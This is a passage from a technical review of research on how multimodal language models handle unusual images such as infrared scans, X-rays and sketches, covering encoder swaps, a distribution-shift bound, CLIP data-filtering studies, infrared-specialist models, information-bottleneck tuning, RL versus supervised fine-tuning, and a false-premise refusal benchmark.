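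*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) finds that some of the loss occurs even later, because visual information can survive inside the language model without affecting the answer. These studies use simple shapes and everyday pictures, so a model can fail to use visual information even when the image is not particularly unusual.

Replacing one part of a model while keeping the rest gives more direct evidence about what each part contributes. For *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs*, Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues (2026) built three multimodal models around successive generations of the LLaMA language model. All three used the same training data and started from the same CLIP encoder, which was trained further along with the rest of each model. On questions about everyday scenes, accuracy rose from 61.8% with LLaMA-1 to 65.6% with LLaMA-3. For written answers about geological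 images, the scores were 78.5, 74.0 and 77.8, and the three models tended to do well and badly on the same images. Horawalavithana and colleagues conclude that the encoder limits performance on such images, so a better language model can do little to help.

One task on the geological images gave a very different result. When the models had to state the latitude and longitude, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 scored zero because they wrote the names of cities and states instead of coordinates, while LLaMA-3 scored 76.5%. A large gain on unusual images can therefore come from better instruction following and geographical knowledge, without any improvement in visual recognition. All three models had also trained on this kind of image, so the experiment tests performance on specialised images more than on unseen ones.

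The largest swap experiment so far changed the encoder. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 vision encoders with three small language models and trained all 210 combinations by the same method. They then looked for a measure that takes little compute and predicts each model's average over 11 ordinary benchmarks. Linear-probe scores for the encoders had rank correlations of only 0.48 to 0.59 with that average.

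Their own measure compares the encoder with the language model. For each captioned image *i*, it finds the *k* images with the most similar visual features, *N<sup>v</sup>*(*i*), and the *k* captions with the most similar representations in the language model, *N<sup>t</sup>*(*i*). The score is the average overlap over *n* images:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^v(i) \cap N^t(i)|}{k}$$

When *k* is 10, a dog photograph contributes 0.4 to the score if four of its ten nearest images also have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption. After adjustments to how it measures similarity, the score had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 with benchmark performance. An encoder seems most useful when it groups images roughly as the language model groups their descriptions, which fits the mapping explanation well. But the benchmarks were ordinary, and encoders that match the language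 model well on everyday photographs may not do so on CT scans.

Training an encoder on the kind of image it will be tested on doesn't always help. In *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a small language model reached 76.68% accuracy with an encoder trained on medical images only through text generation, compared with 79.77% with the original CLIP encoder. Adding a second training goal that preserved the relations between parts of an image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.4 points across all four settings tested.

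There is also evidence that a language model can make up for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the self-attention in three models with CLIP-based encoders. When the visual features contained less context from the rest of the image, the language model could largely recover the lost performance. This works only if the remaining features still contain the relevant detail. The language model may be able to recognize a partly hidden dog, but not a faint shadow on an X-ray that the encoder never represented.

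### A limit on the loss under distribution shift

Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, approached the problem mathematically. They asked how much worse a model's answers can become as its inputs move away from the data used for instruction tuning. Their starting point is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

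$$I(X;Y) = E\left[\log\frac{P(X,Y)}{P(X)\,P(Y)}\right]$$

Here *X* is the image together with the question, and *Y* is the answer. The value is zero if the answer is unrelated to the input. It also depends on the subject, because descriptions of holiday photographs vary more than descriptions of chest X-rays. Oh and colleagues therefore subtract the mutual information of the reference answers from that of the model's answers *Ŷ*, and call the result effective mutual information:

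$$EMI = I(X;\hat{Y}) - I(X;Y)$$

Suppose a model's mutual information is 2.0 on everyday images and 1.0 on medical ones, and the reference answers' values are 2.2 and 1.1. Subtracting the reference values from the model's gives effective values of −0.2 and −0.1. By this measure the model does slightly better on medical images, although its raw value there is half as large.

The main theorem limits how far effective mutual information can fall between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. In its simpler form, it assumes that the relations between image and question, and between input and correct answer, stay the same:

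$$EMI_{ID} - EMI_{OOD} \leq \hat{H}\left(\sqrt{D_{image}} + \sqrt{D_{text}}\right) + 8\Delta^{1/4}$$

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. One *D* compares the images and the other compares the questions. *Ĥ* reflects how varied the correct answers and the model's answers can be, and Δ measures how much the overall mix of the model's answers differs from that of the reference answers. The possible loss grows with the change in the images, the change in the questions, and the model's existing mismatch with the reference answers. A more general version adds terms for changes in the relations that the simpler one holds fixed.

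Oh and colleagues tested two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT under 61 distribution shifts. The 34 synthetic shifts combined blur or frost on the image with typing errors or replaced words in the question. The 27 natural shifts combined harder images with translations into six languages. The researchers compared effective mutual information with the win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the reference.

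| Quantities compared | Synthetic shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mutual information and win rate (rank correlation, range over four models) | 0.65 to 0.79 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Loss of effective mutual information and its upper limit (Pearson, all models) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The measure therefore followed judged performance fairly well. For natural shifts, a correlation of 0.57 means the limit accounts for about a third of the variation in the loss (0.57² = 0.32). Only nine of the 61 shifts changed the image alone, while ten changed only the text and 42 changed both. None used infrared or medical scans as a separate condition.

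This is also only an upper limit, so the model may lose almost nothing even under a large shift. The limit can be very loose, because its last term is large even when Δ is tiny. A Δ of 0.0001 adds 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 to the permitted loss, and a Δ of 0.01 adds 2.5, more than all the mutual information in the example above.

The theorem helps little with the drop claim. The images and questions change in the same way for every model, so the limit can differ between models only through *Ĥ* and Δ, and it has no term for general capability. Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether answers are right. If a model always wrote "healthy" for diseased scans and "diseased" for healthy ones, its answers would carry as much information about the scans as correct answers would. Effective mutual information could therefore miss the fault that Zhang and colleagues favour as an explanation, a link to the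 wrong concept, if the model made the mistake consistently.

### Training without sketches

If distance from the training data matters, removing unusual images from that data should make the model worse at recognizing such images. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to the kinds of images it was trained on, but had not identified which kinds mattered. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first examined the training images most similar to the test images.

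Researchers combined about 200 million web images from LAION with ImageNet's training photographs. They then removed every web image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet photograph was, measuring similarity with CLIP's image features. This took out 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. A CLIP model trained on the remainder scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches of ImageNet's classes, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on everything. A similar filter for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy on its drawings and other renditions from 72.9% to 69.5%.

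The drop in accuracy on sketches was small compared with CLIP's advantage. Based on the trend for ImageNet classifiers, Mayilvahanan and colleagues would have expected about 14% accuracy on sketches, and the filtered model still scored about 31 points higher. They concluded that close resemblance between training and test images was not the main reason for CLIP's performance. They also noted that many other sketches remained in the training data. For example, a filter that removes sketches of dogs resembling the test pictures may leave many sketches of cats.

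*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) addressed this gap a year later, with a largely overlapping team. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train a classifier that separates natural images from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At least 6.4% of the earlier filtered data were renditions. They set the classifier so that about 98% of the images it labelled natural were natural, used it to collect 57 million images, and trained CLIP on those alone. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, since some rendition tests contained ordinary photographs.

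| Training data (57 million images in each case) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural images and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Compared with training on a random selection of the same size, training without renditions lowered accuracy on renditions by 21.8 points and slightly raised accuracy on natural images. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions, recovering all of the loss, and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. This is close to a direct test of the sufficiency claim, because one kind of image was left out of training and then put back while accuracy on natural images hardly changed.

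The 2023 and 2024 results are consistent if CLIP can combine a familiar style with a familiar object. Removing the closest matches would then have only a modest effect, as the 2023 filter did, because the model could still learn what sketches look like from other sketches and what dogs look like from photographs. Removing nearly every sketch would leave it with few examples of the style to learn from. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

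These were small CLIP models with accuracies near 40%, not complete multimodal models. Because CLIP matches images with phrases, a low score could come from poor features or from a failure to link the features to the words. Training a linear probe on the encoder that had seen only natural images would help distinguish these causes.

### Broader data as a common cause

In the results so far, recognition seems to fail at different points for different tasks. For some scans and skin lesions, the features seem adequate, but the model doesn't link them to the right concept. For geological images, the encoder may be the limit, while for coordinates, success depended on the form of the answer. Data coverage can explain more than one of these failures, because training on captioned X-rays could improve both the features an encoder extracts from them and the links between those features and medical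 terms.

If coverage matters this much, it could be a common cause of higher general capability and higher OOD scores. Suppose that breadth of training data has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability and 0.8 with OOD scores, and that nothing else connects the two. Their correlation with each other is then

$$r = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

This correlation is about equal to the best available estimate for *MultiTrust*'s sensor task, 0.71. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that a correlation of this size can occur even if general capability has no effect on OOD scores. If breadth were the only connection, a better language model trained on the same images would raise general scores without changing recognition of sensor images.

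Training on natural images seems to help models recognize renditions such as sketches, but training on renditions improves this much more efficiently. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models on between 4 million and 57 million natural images, with no renditions. Accuracy on renditions rose as natural images were added, and consistently reached around 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on a random web selection of the same size. Models that began with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

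Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect similar results for other kinds of image but left the experiments to future work. The benefit from ordinary photographs could well be smaller for X-rays and thermal images than for sketches. A sketch of a dog has much the same outline as a photograph of one, but few ordinary photographs contain anything that looks like a collapsed lung.

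## Training and prompting aimed at unusual images

CLIP models learned to recognise sketches and paintings far more efficiently from examples of them than from extra photographs. If complete multimodal models behave similarly, *MultiTrust* was right that raising scores on sensor images would require work on those images specifically. Some developers have trained models on the target images. Others, partly to avoid collecting them, have changed the training method, the picture the model receives or how long it reasons.

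### Models trained on infrared images

Infrared cameras are common in surveillance and aerial monitoring, but few of their images come with text. *IRGPT* (2025) describes this shortage as an obstacle to building infrared models, and notes that general multimodal models frequently hallucinate on infrared images. The IRGPT model was further pre-trained on infrared images with text and then fine-tuned on instructions, using only images from real cameras. The paper's benchmark has nine types of task, including recognition and localisation.

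*Thermo-VL* (2026) deals with the shortage by using a generator to make aligned thermal versions of photographs that already have captions and questions. It combines these pairs with real pairs of ordinary and thermal images. Because both images in a pair show the same scene, one pair can supply questions about the photograph, the thermal image, or both.

*IRGPT* objects that the quality of synthetic images is limited by their generator. For example, a photograph of a parked car doesn't show whether the engine is warm, so the generator has to guess. If it always makes the bonnet bright, a model trained on its output may learn that every car has just been driven. The Thermo-VL benchmark should expose some such errors, since it uses only real image pairs and questions screened by people.

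Fine-tuning also improved results in *ThermEval* (2026), a thermal benchmark, but not enough for safety-critical use. *ThermEval* attributes the main limitation to weak grounding in the thermal signal and too much reliance on language priors, not to a lack of capacity. If that is right, a larger model of the same kind would not solve the problem by itself. But the limited gains could also mean that the training set was too small or too uniform.

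### When an unusual domain becomes ordinary

Once a model has trained on thousands of infrared images, infrared is no longer out-of-distribution for it. A higher infrared score then shows that the model has learned this domain, not that it handles unfamiliar images better in general.

For a hospital with X-rays, this objection hardly matters. Its radiologists want correct answers about X-rays, and making X-rays in-distribution is exactly the aim. The objection applies to developers who claim that their training method makes a model more robust. To support that claim, they need to test the model on a domain that they left out of training, as in this invented example:

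| Test | Before training | Infrared training, method A | Infrared training, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared images | 45 | 70 | 70 |
| X-rays, absent from this training | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Ordinary photographs | 80 | 76 | 80 |

Both methods raise the score on infrared images by 25 points, but only method B gives any evidence of wider robustness, and method A also lowers the score on photographs by 4 points. A held-out test is useful within one domain too, because a model may learn features specific to one camera or hospital. Some of Miller and colleagues' tissue-slide classifiers were 95% accurate at the hospitals they had trained on but close to chance at a new one.

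*Beyond Omni* (2026) trained a model on several thermal datasets, including part of IRGPT's, and tested it on two infrared benchmarks. The paper measured accuracy on the Infrared-LLaVA benchmark both with and without fine-tuning for its tasks, and on IF-Bench only without such fine-tuning. The IF-Bench result is better evidence that the model can handle new infrared questions, although the benchmark's images come from 23 existing datasets and some may resemble the training images. Neither benchmark tests transfer to a different sensor.

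A method can also adapt a model to the test domain with very few human labels. In *Machine Vision Therapy* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a multimodal model corrects the labels that a CLIP classifier gives to images from a new domain:

1. The classifier labels all the new images, and people check a small sample from each class to find out which classes it confuses.
2. The multimodal model sees a correct example of the predicted class, an example of a class often mistaken for it, and the new image. It then judges whether the predicted label is true.
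3. The method averages the probability the model gives to "True" with the classifier's confidence. If the average is too low, the multimodal model considers the other likely classes.
4. The classifier trains on the corrected labels.

Suppose the classifier is 90% confident that a sketch shows a wolf, but the multimodal model gives that label only a 20% chance. The average is 55%, so whether the label is kept depends on the threshold. The method can work only if the multimodal model recognises the new images better than the classifier does. On tissue slides, where GPT-4V and Gemini scored close to chance, their corrections would probably have added as many errors as they removed.

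### Specialists against newer general models

Researchers can test whether general progress can replace work aimed at unusual images by comparing a fine-tuned older model with a newer general model on the same test. Suppose the older model scores 50 on infrared images and 70 after fine-tuning, while its successor scores 72 without any infrared training. General progress has then caught up with fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning raises the successor to 85, it still adds 13 points. Researchers therefore need all four scores, along with some assurance that the successor's developers did not add infrared images to its training data without disclosing it.

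*IF-Bench* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 general-purpose models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images. Each model answered every question eight times, with the options in four different orders in both English and Chinese, and its score was the average.

Larger models did consistently better, and open models performed about as well as closed ones. This is good evidence that general capability carries over to infrared images to some extent, and it is more recent than the BenchLMM results, where rankings on photographs correlated only weakly with rankings on infrared images. The models still struggled with fine details. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' limitations and partly to the difference between infrared images and the ordinary photographs that dominate their training.

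The benchmark could favour the Qwen family, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the first version of most questions. People then corrected them and cut the total from 4,628 to 680. Correcting and cutting questions removes wrong answers but doesn't add the kinds of question that Qwen wouldn't generate, although the reviewers did add some questions of their own.

The linear probes described in the previous section were in effect small specialists in X-rays and satellite images, and they scored far above Gemini, a much larger general model. But Gemini did much better on X-rays in the simplified test. The version of Gemini tested is also several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how a probe would compare with a current model.

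Specialist training doesn't always help either. In *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders*, an encoder trained on medical images with text generation as the only objective did worse than the original CLIP encoder. The training method seems to matter as well as whether the model sees the target images.

### Turning an infrared image into a photograph

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons to avoid fine-tuning on infrared images. Good infrared data with text is scarce, each new model would need its own fine-tuning, and the training might lower performance on ordinary tasks. Their alternative, GenViP, changes the input rather than the answering model.

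An image-editing model first converts the infrared picture into a colour photograph with the same layout. The multimodal model then receives both pictures, with a short explanation of what infrared images show. It needs the original because the conversion removes information about heat. For example, the model could not tell from the colour version alone which of two cars had a warm engine.

The conversion can't add evidence about the scene. Let *D* be a fact about it, such as the number of pedestrians, *X* the infrared image and *X′* the converted version. If the editor has no other access to the scene, then

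$$I(D;X') \leq I(D;X)$$

where *I* is mutual information. The converted image can therefore help only by presenting the same evidence in a form that the encoder handles better. This fits the explanation that many failures come from a missing link between features and concepts. But an editor can also draw a convincing person where the original had a warm patch on a wall, and the multimodal model might then count that person.

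GenViP improved results across a range of models by up to 7% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 70 to about 75. Zhang and colleagues report that the method outperformed two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-Seed-Vision-1.6. That makes it attractive for users of open models, but comparing the underlying models would require giving all of them the converted images.

The GenViP paper calls its method training-free, which is true of the model that answers the questions. But the best version uses an open image editor fine-tuned on 50,000 pairs of ordinary and thermal images, selected from more than 300,000 candidates. The editor therefore does much of the direct work on infrared images instead of the multimodal model. This still has a practical advantage, because one editor can serve every multimodal model, including future ones.

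### Thinking longer about a picture

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. On IF-Bench, this "thinking mode" improved reasoning and the understanding of heat patterns, but lowered accuracy on fine-grained perception, which includes locating and counting objects. *DatBench* had similarly found that extra computation improved reasoning and made perception worse.

The limit on image conversion also applies to reasoning. A model reasons from the visual tokens it already has, so if the encoder has merged two distant pedestrians into one bright shape, reasoning can't separate them. It can still help the model use what the encoder did capture. To explain why several people look equally bright, for instance, the model has to connect brightness with temperature and then infer a cause.

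This doesn't explain why perception gets worse. A long answer may give the model more opportunities to rely on prior associations instead of the image, which would match the reliance on language that *ThermEval* describes. Unreadable replies could also be responsible, though Zhang and colleagues reduced that risk by using a second language model to extract an answer whenever a reply didn't match one of the options.

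The results on altered photographs were more favourable. Reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on altered MMMU-Pro pictures by more than 4 points, although the drop in accuracy between the original and altered pictures also grew. Many of those questions require several steps of inference, so the extra reasoning could help more than it would in simply counting people.

### Discarding irrelevant detail

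Improvement on images a model never trained on would be better evidence of general robustness. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to achieve this by making a model discard details that don't help it answer. Its first author also led the theoretical work on effective mutual information, which suggested that performance can fall further as inputs move away from the training data.

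The method uses the information bottleneck principle. For an input *X*, an answer *Y* and the model's internal representation *Z*, the aim is to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

The first term rewards information about the answer, and the second penalises information about the input. The constant *β* sets the strength of the penalty. For the question "Is there a dog?", an animal's shape is worth keeping, but the photograph's grain is not.

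These quantities are too hard to calculate exactly, so the method uses an approximation. Oh and colleagues added a small network after layer 24 of the language model's 32 layers. For each token, it outputs a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*² in every dimension, and the model draws a random value from that normal distribution. The next layer receives a mixture of the original and random values, with the random share rising to half during training. In the simpler version, training adds a penalty for differing from a standard normal distribution:

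$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

A dimension with *μ* = 0 and *σ*² = 1 has no penalty but carries no information about the input. With *μ* = 1 and *σ*² = 0.25, the penalty is 0.82. Training therefore favors storing precise information only when it improves the answers enough to outweigh the penalty.

Oh and colleagues used the usual LLaVA data to train LLaVA-1.5 and Prism, a model with two vision encoders, each with and without this bottleneck. They then altered the test pictures in nine ways, including blur, noise and weather effects. They used two tests: POPE, which asks whether an object is present, and a set of 90 open questions about everyday photographs, where GPT-4o compares each answer with a reference answer. The drops below were calculated from the published averages.

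| Model | POPE: original | Altered | Drop | Open questions: original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.98 | 84.12 | 2.86 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 4.4 |
| With bottleneck | 87.81 | 84.99 | 2.82 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.14 | 84.02 | 3.12 | 76.9 | 73.5 | 3.4 |
| With bottleneck | 87.32 | 84.65 | 2.67 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 2.6 |
| Prism-7B | 87.54 | 85.29 | 2.25 | 79.4 | 75.3 | 4.1 |
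| With bottleneck | 88.11 | 85.52 | 2.59 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 2.8 |

All six scores on altered pictures improved, but by less than a point each. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained almost as much on the original pictures as on the altered ones, so most of its improvement was general. Effective robustness is meant to account for such general gains. On the open questions, the drop from original to altered pictures shrank in all three models, but for LLaVA-1.5-7B this was mostly because its score on the original pictures fell.

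General performance changed little. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average over four broad benchmarks stayed at 50.9, although its score on MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, fell from 35.6 to 34.5. Training took about a fifth longer. The gains were larger when Oh and colleagues both altered the picture and translated the question, with Prism rising from 53.8 to 63.2. They didn't test separately on infrared images or medical scans, so it isn't known whether the bottleneck helps with those. It might even remove useful details, because what is irrelevant in an everyday photograph can decide the answer on an X-ray.

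Another way to pursue robustness without training on the target images is to train the encoder to resist adversarial attacks. In MultiTrust-X, replacing LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder with one trained this way lowered the model's OOD sub-score by about 10 points. Resistance to adversarial attacks evidently doesn't guarantee better performance on OOD images.

### Learning from rewards instead of reference answers

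Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a reference answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, using the same starting point and amount of computation for both.

In a card game, the model was shown four cards and had to combine their numbers to make 24. It was trained on spades and clubs, then tested on hearts and diamonds. In a navigation task, it had to follow written directions through street scenes by recognising landmarks. It was trained on routes in New York, then tested in other cities.

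| Test | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Routes in other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The three navigation scores are all multiples of 1/18, which suggests that the test has only 18 routes. If so, the apparent harm from supervised fine-tuning is a difference of one route, but reinforcement learning raised the number of successes from 3 to 14, far too large an increase to be chance.

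Reinforcement learning also made the model better at recognising the cards, while more supervised fine-tuning made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that supervised training neglects recognition because the reference answers contain many more words of reasoning than words about the cards. But in a text-only version of the card game, reinforcement learning needed some supervised fine-tuning first, because without it the model rambled and the program had nothing to score. Reinforcement learning also failed to rescue a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

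These shifts are much milder than the shift from photographs to X-rays. Red playing cards probably weren't rare in Llama's original training data, and were missing only from the fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows how well a newly trained skill extends to similar pictures, which is a narrower question than whether a model can interpret images from a sensor it has hardly ever encountered.

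### Hard examples and forgotten drawings

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes largely from the examples it learns from. In the version they tested, known as GRPO, the model answers each question several times. Each answer's influence depends on how its reward *r* compares with the group's mean and standard deviation *s*:

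$$A = \frac{r-\bar{r}}{s}$$

Suppose six of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. If all eight answers are wrong, *A* is zero for each, and the model learns almost nothing from that question. Supervised fine-tuning still trains on the question, pushing the model towards an answer it never gave by itself.

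Lu and colleagues tested this by using the same eight attempts to sort the training questions by difficulty. Questions were easy if every answer was right, hard if every answer was wrong, and medium otherwise. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B briefly on 400 examples, then trained it on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. With sets of equal size, training on hard questions lowered its accuracy on the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R from 57.3% to 43.3%, while training on medium questions raised it slightly, to 58.7%. Both sets improved accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 7 points.

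They then compared longer training runs on the full set with a run that left out the hard questions, and tested the models on ImageNet-A's difficult photographs.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first 400 examples | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, all questions | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 |
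| Supervised fine-tuning, no hard questions | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 |

Reinforcement learning did better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning on both OOD tests, but supervised fine-tuning without the hard questions did better still. It was also several times faster, even counting the time spent sorting the questions. This supports Lu and colleagues' explanation, although they trained only fairly small models and in most cases adjusted only a small set of added weights.

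Compared with the starting model in the first row, all three methods raised accuracy on photographs by more than 12 points but lowered it on renditions. Reinforcement learning "generalises better" here mainly in the sense that it loses less of what the model could already do. Averaged over these two OOD tests and two others about locating objects, the starting model scores 59.1. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowers this to 57.6, reinforcement learning raises it to 59.5, and leaving out the hard questions raises it to 61.1 (the paper prints 62.1, but its four scores average 61.1).

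Accuracy on renditions fell much more when training could change all of the model's weights. It was only 28.4% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and about 47% after either reinforcement learning or supervised training on medium questions alone. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of photographs may therefore damage its ability to recognise drawings without noticing, because its score on photographs goes up.

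The scoring rule may account for part of the loss. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label exactly, ignoring capitalization. A question could therefore be "hard" because the model used a reasonable synonym, and some answers marked wrong on ImageNet-R may also have been reasonable names for what the drawing showed.

### Shifted questions and questions without an answer

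*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 41,000 image-question pairs in which the image is ordinary but the question is misleading. "OOC" stands for out-of-context, so the benchmark measures something different from performance on unusual images, but it does show the drawbacks that training a model for shifted inputs can have.

The benchmark separates questions that a model should still answer from those it should refuse, such as what a dog is holding when there is no dog in the picture. Of the answerable questions, some contain a false premise that doesn't affect the answer, some have two parts of which only one is answerable, and some describe the wrong scene. For example, a question may ask what is on the table at a formal dinner when the picture was taken on a beach. If there is a table in the picture, the model should say what is on it.

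Zhu and colleagues report refusing and answering separately, because a model that refuses everything would get full marks for refusing and none for answering. They used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In the table, refusal quality is the judges' average rating of how well a reply recognises and explains what is missing. MMStar is a general multimodal benchmark.

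| Model | Training | Accuracy on answerable questions | Refusal quality | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | None | 76.0 | 14.5 | 64.19 |
| | Supervised | 90.0 | 27.0 | 58.95 |
| | DPO | 79.5 | 20.5 | 61.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 82.0 | 43.0 | 65.13 |
| | Supervised | 84.0 | 49.5 | 61.39 |
| | DPO | 80.5 | 44.5 | 63.48 |
| InternVL3-2B | None | 82.0 | 27.5 | 60.77 |
| | Supervised | 80.0 | 41.0 | 56.43 |
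| | DPO | 81.5 | 31.0 | 58.64 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved refusals the most in every model but also reduced general ability the most, by 3.7 to 5.2 points on MMStar. DPO had smaller effects on both. The accuracies on answerable questions are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 questions and a standard error of nearly 3 points. The 14-point gain for Qwen3-VL-2B is therefore probably real, but the other changes in accuracy on these questions could easily be due to chance.

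Prompting had a similar trade-off. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse when necessary improved its refusals but made it worse at the answerable questions, while asking it to reason step by step gave a better balance. Reasoning plausibly helps here because the model has to separate a false premise from the part of the question it can answer from the picture.

Zhu and colleagues also found that larger or generally stronger models were not always better at refusing. But some of the differences between models may have little to do with vision. When the researchers removed the images from questions that a model should refuse, Gemma-4-26B scored 92% for refusal and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4%. A high refusal score can therefore come from a general tendency to refuse or from clues in the wording, even if the model hasn't checked the question against the image.
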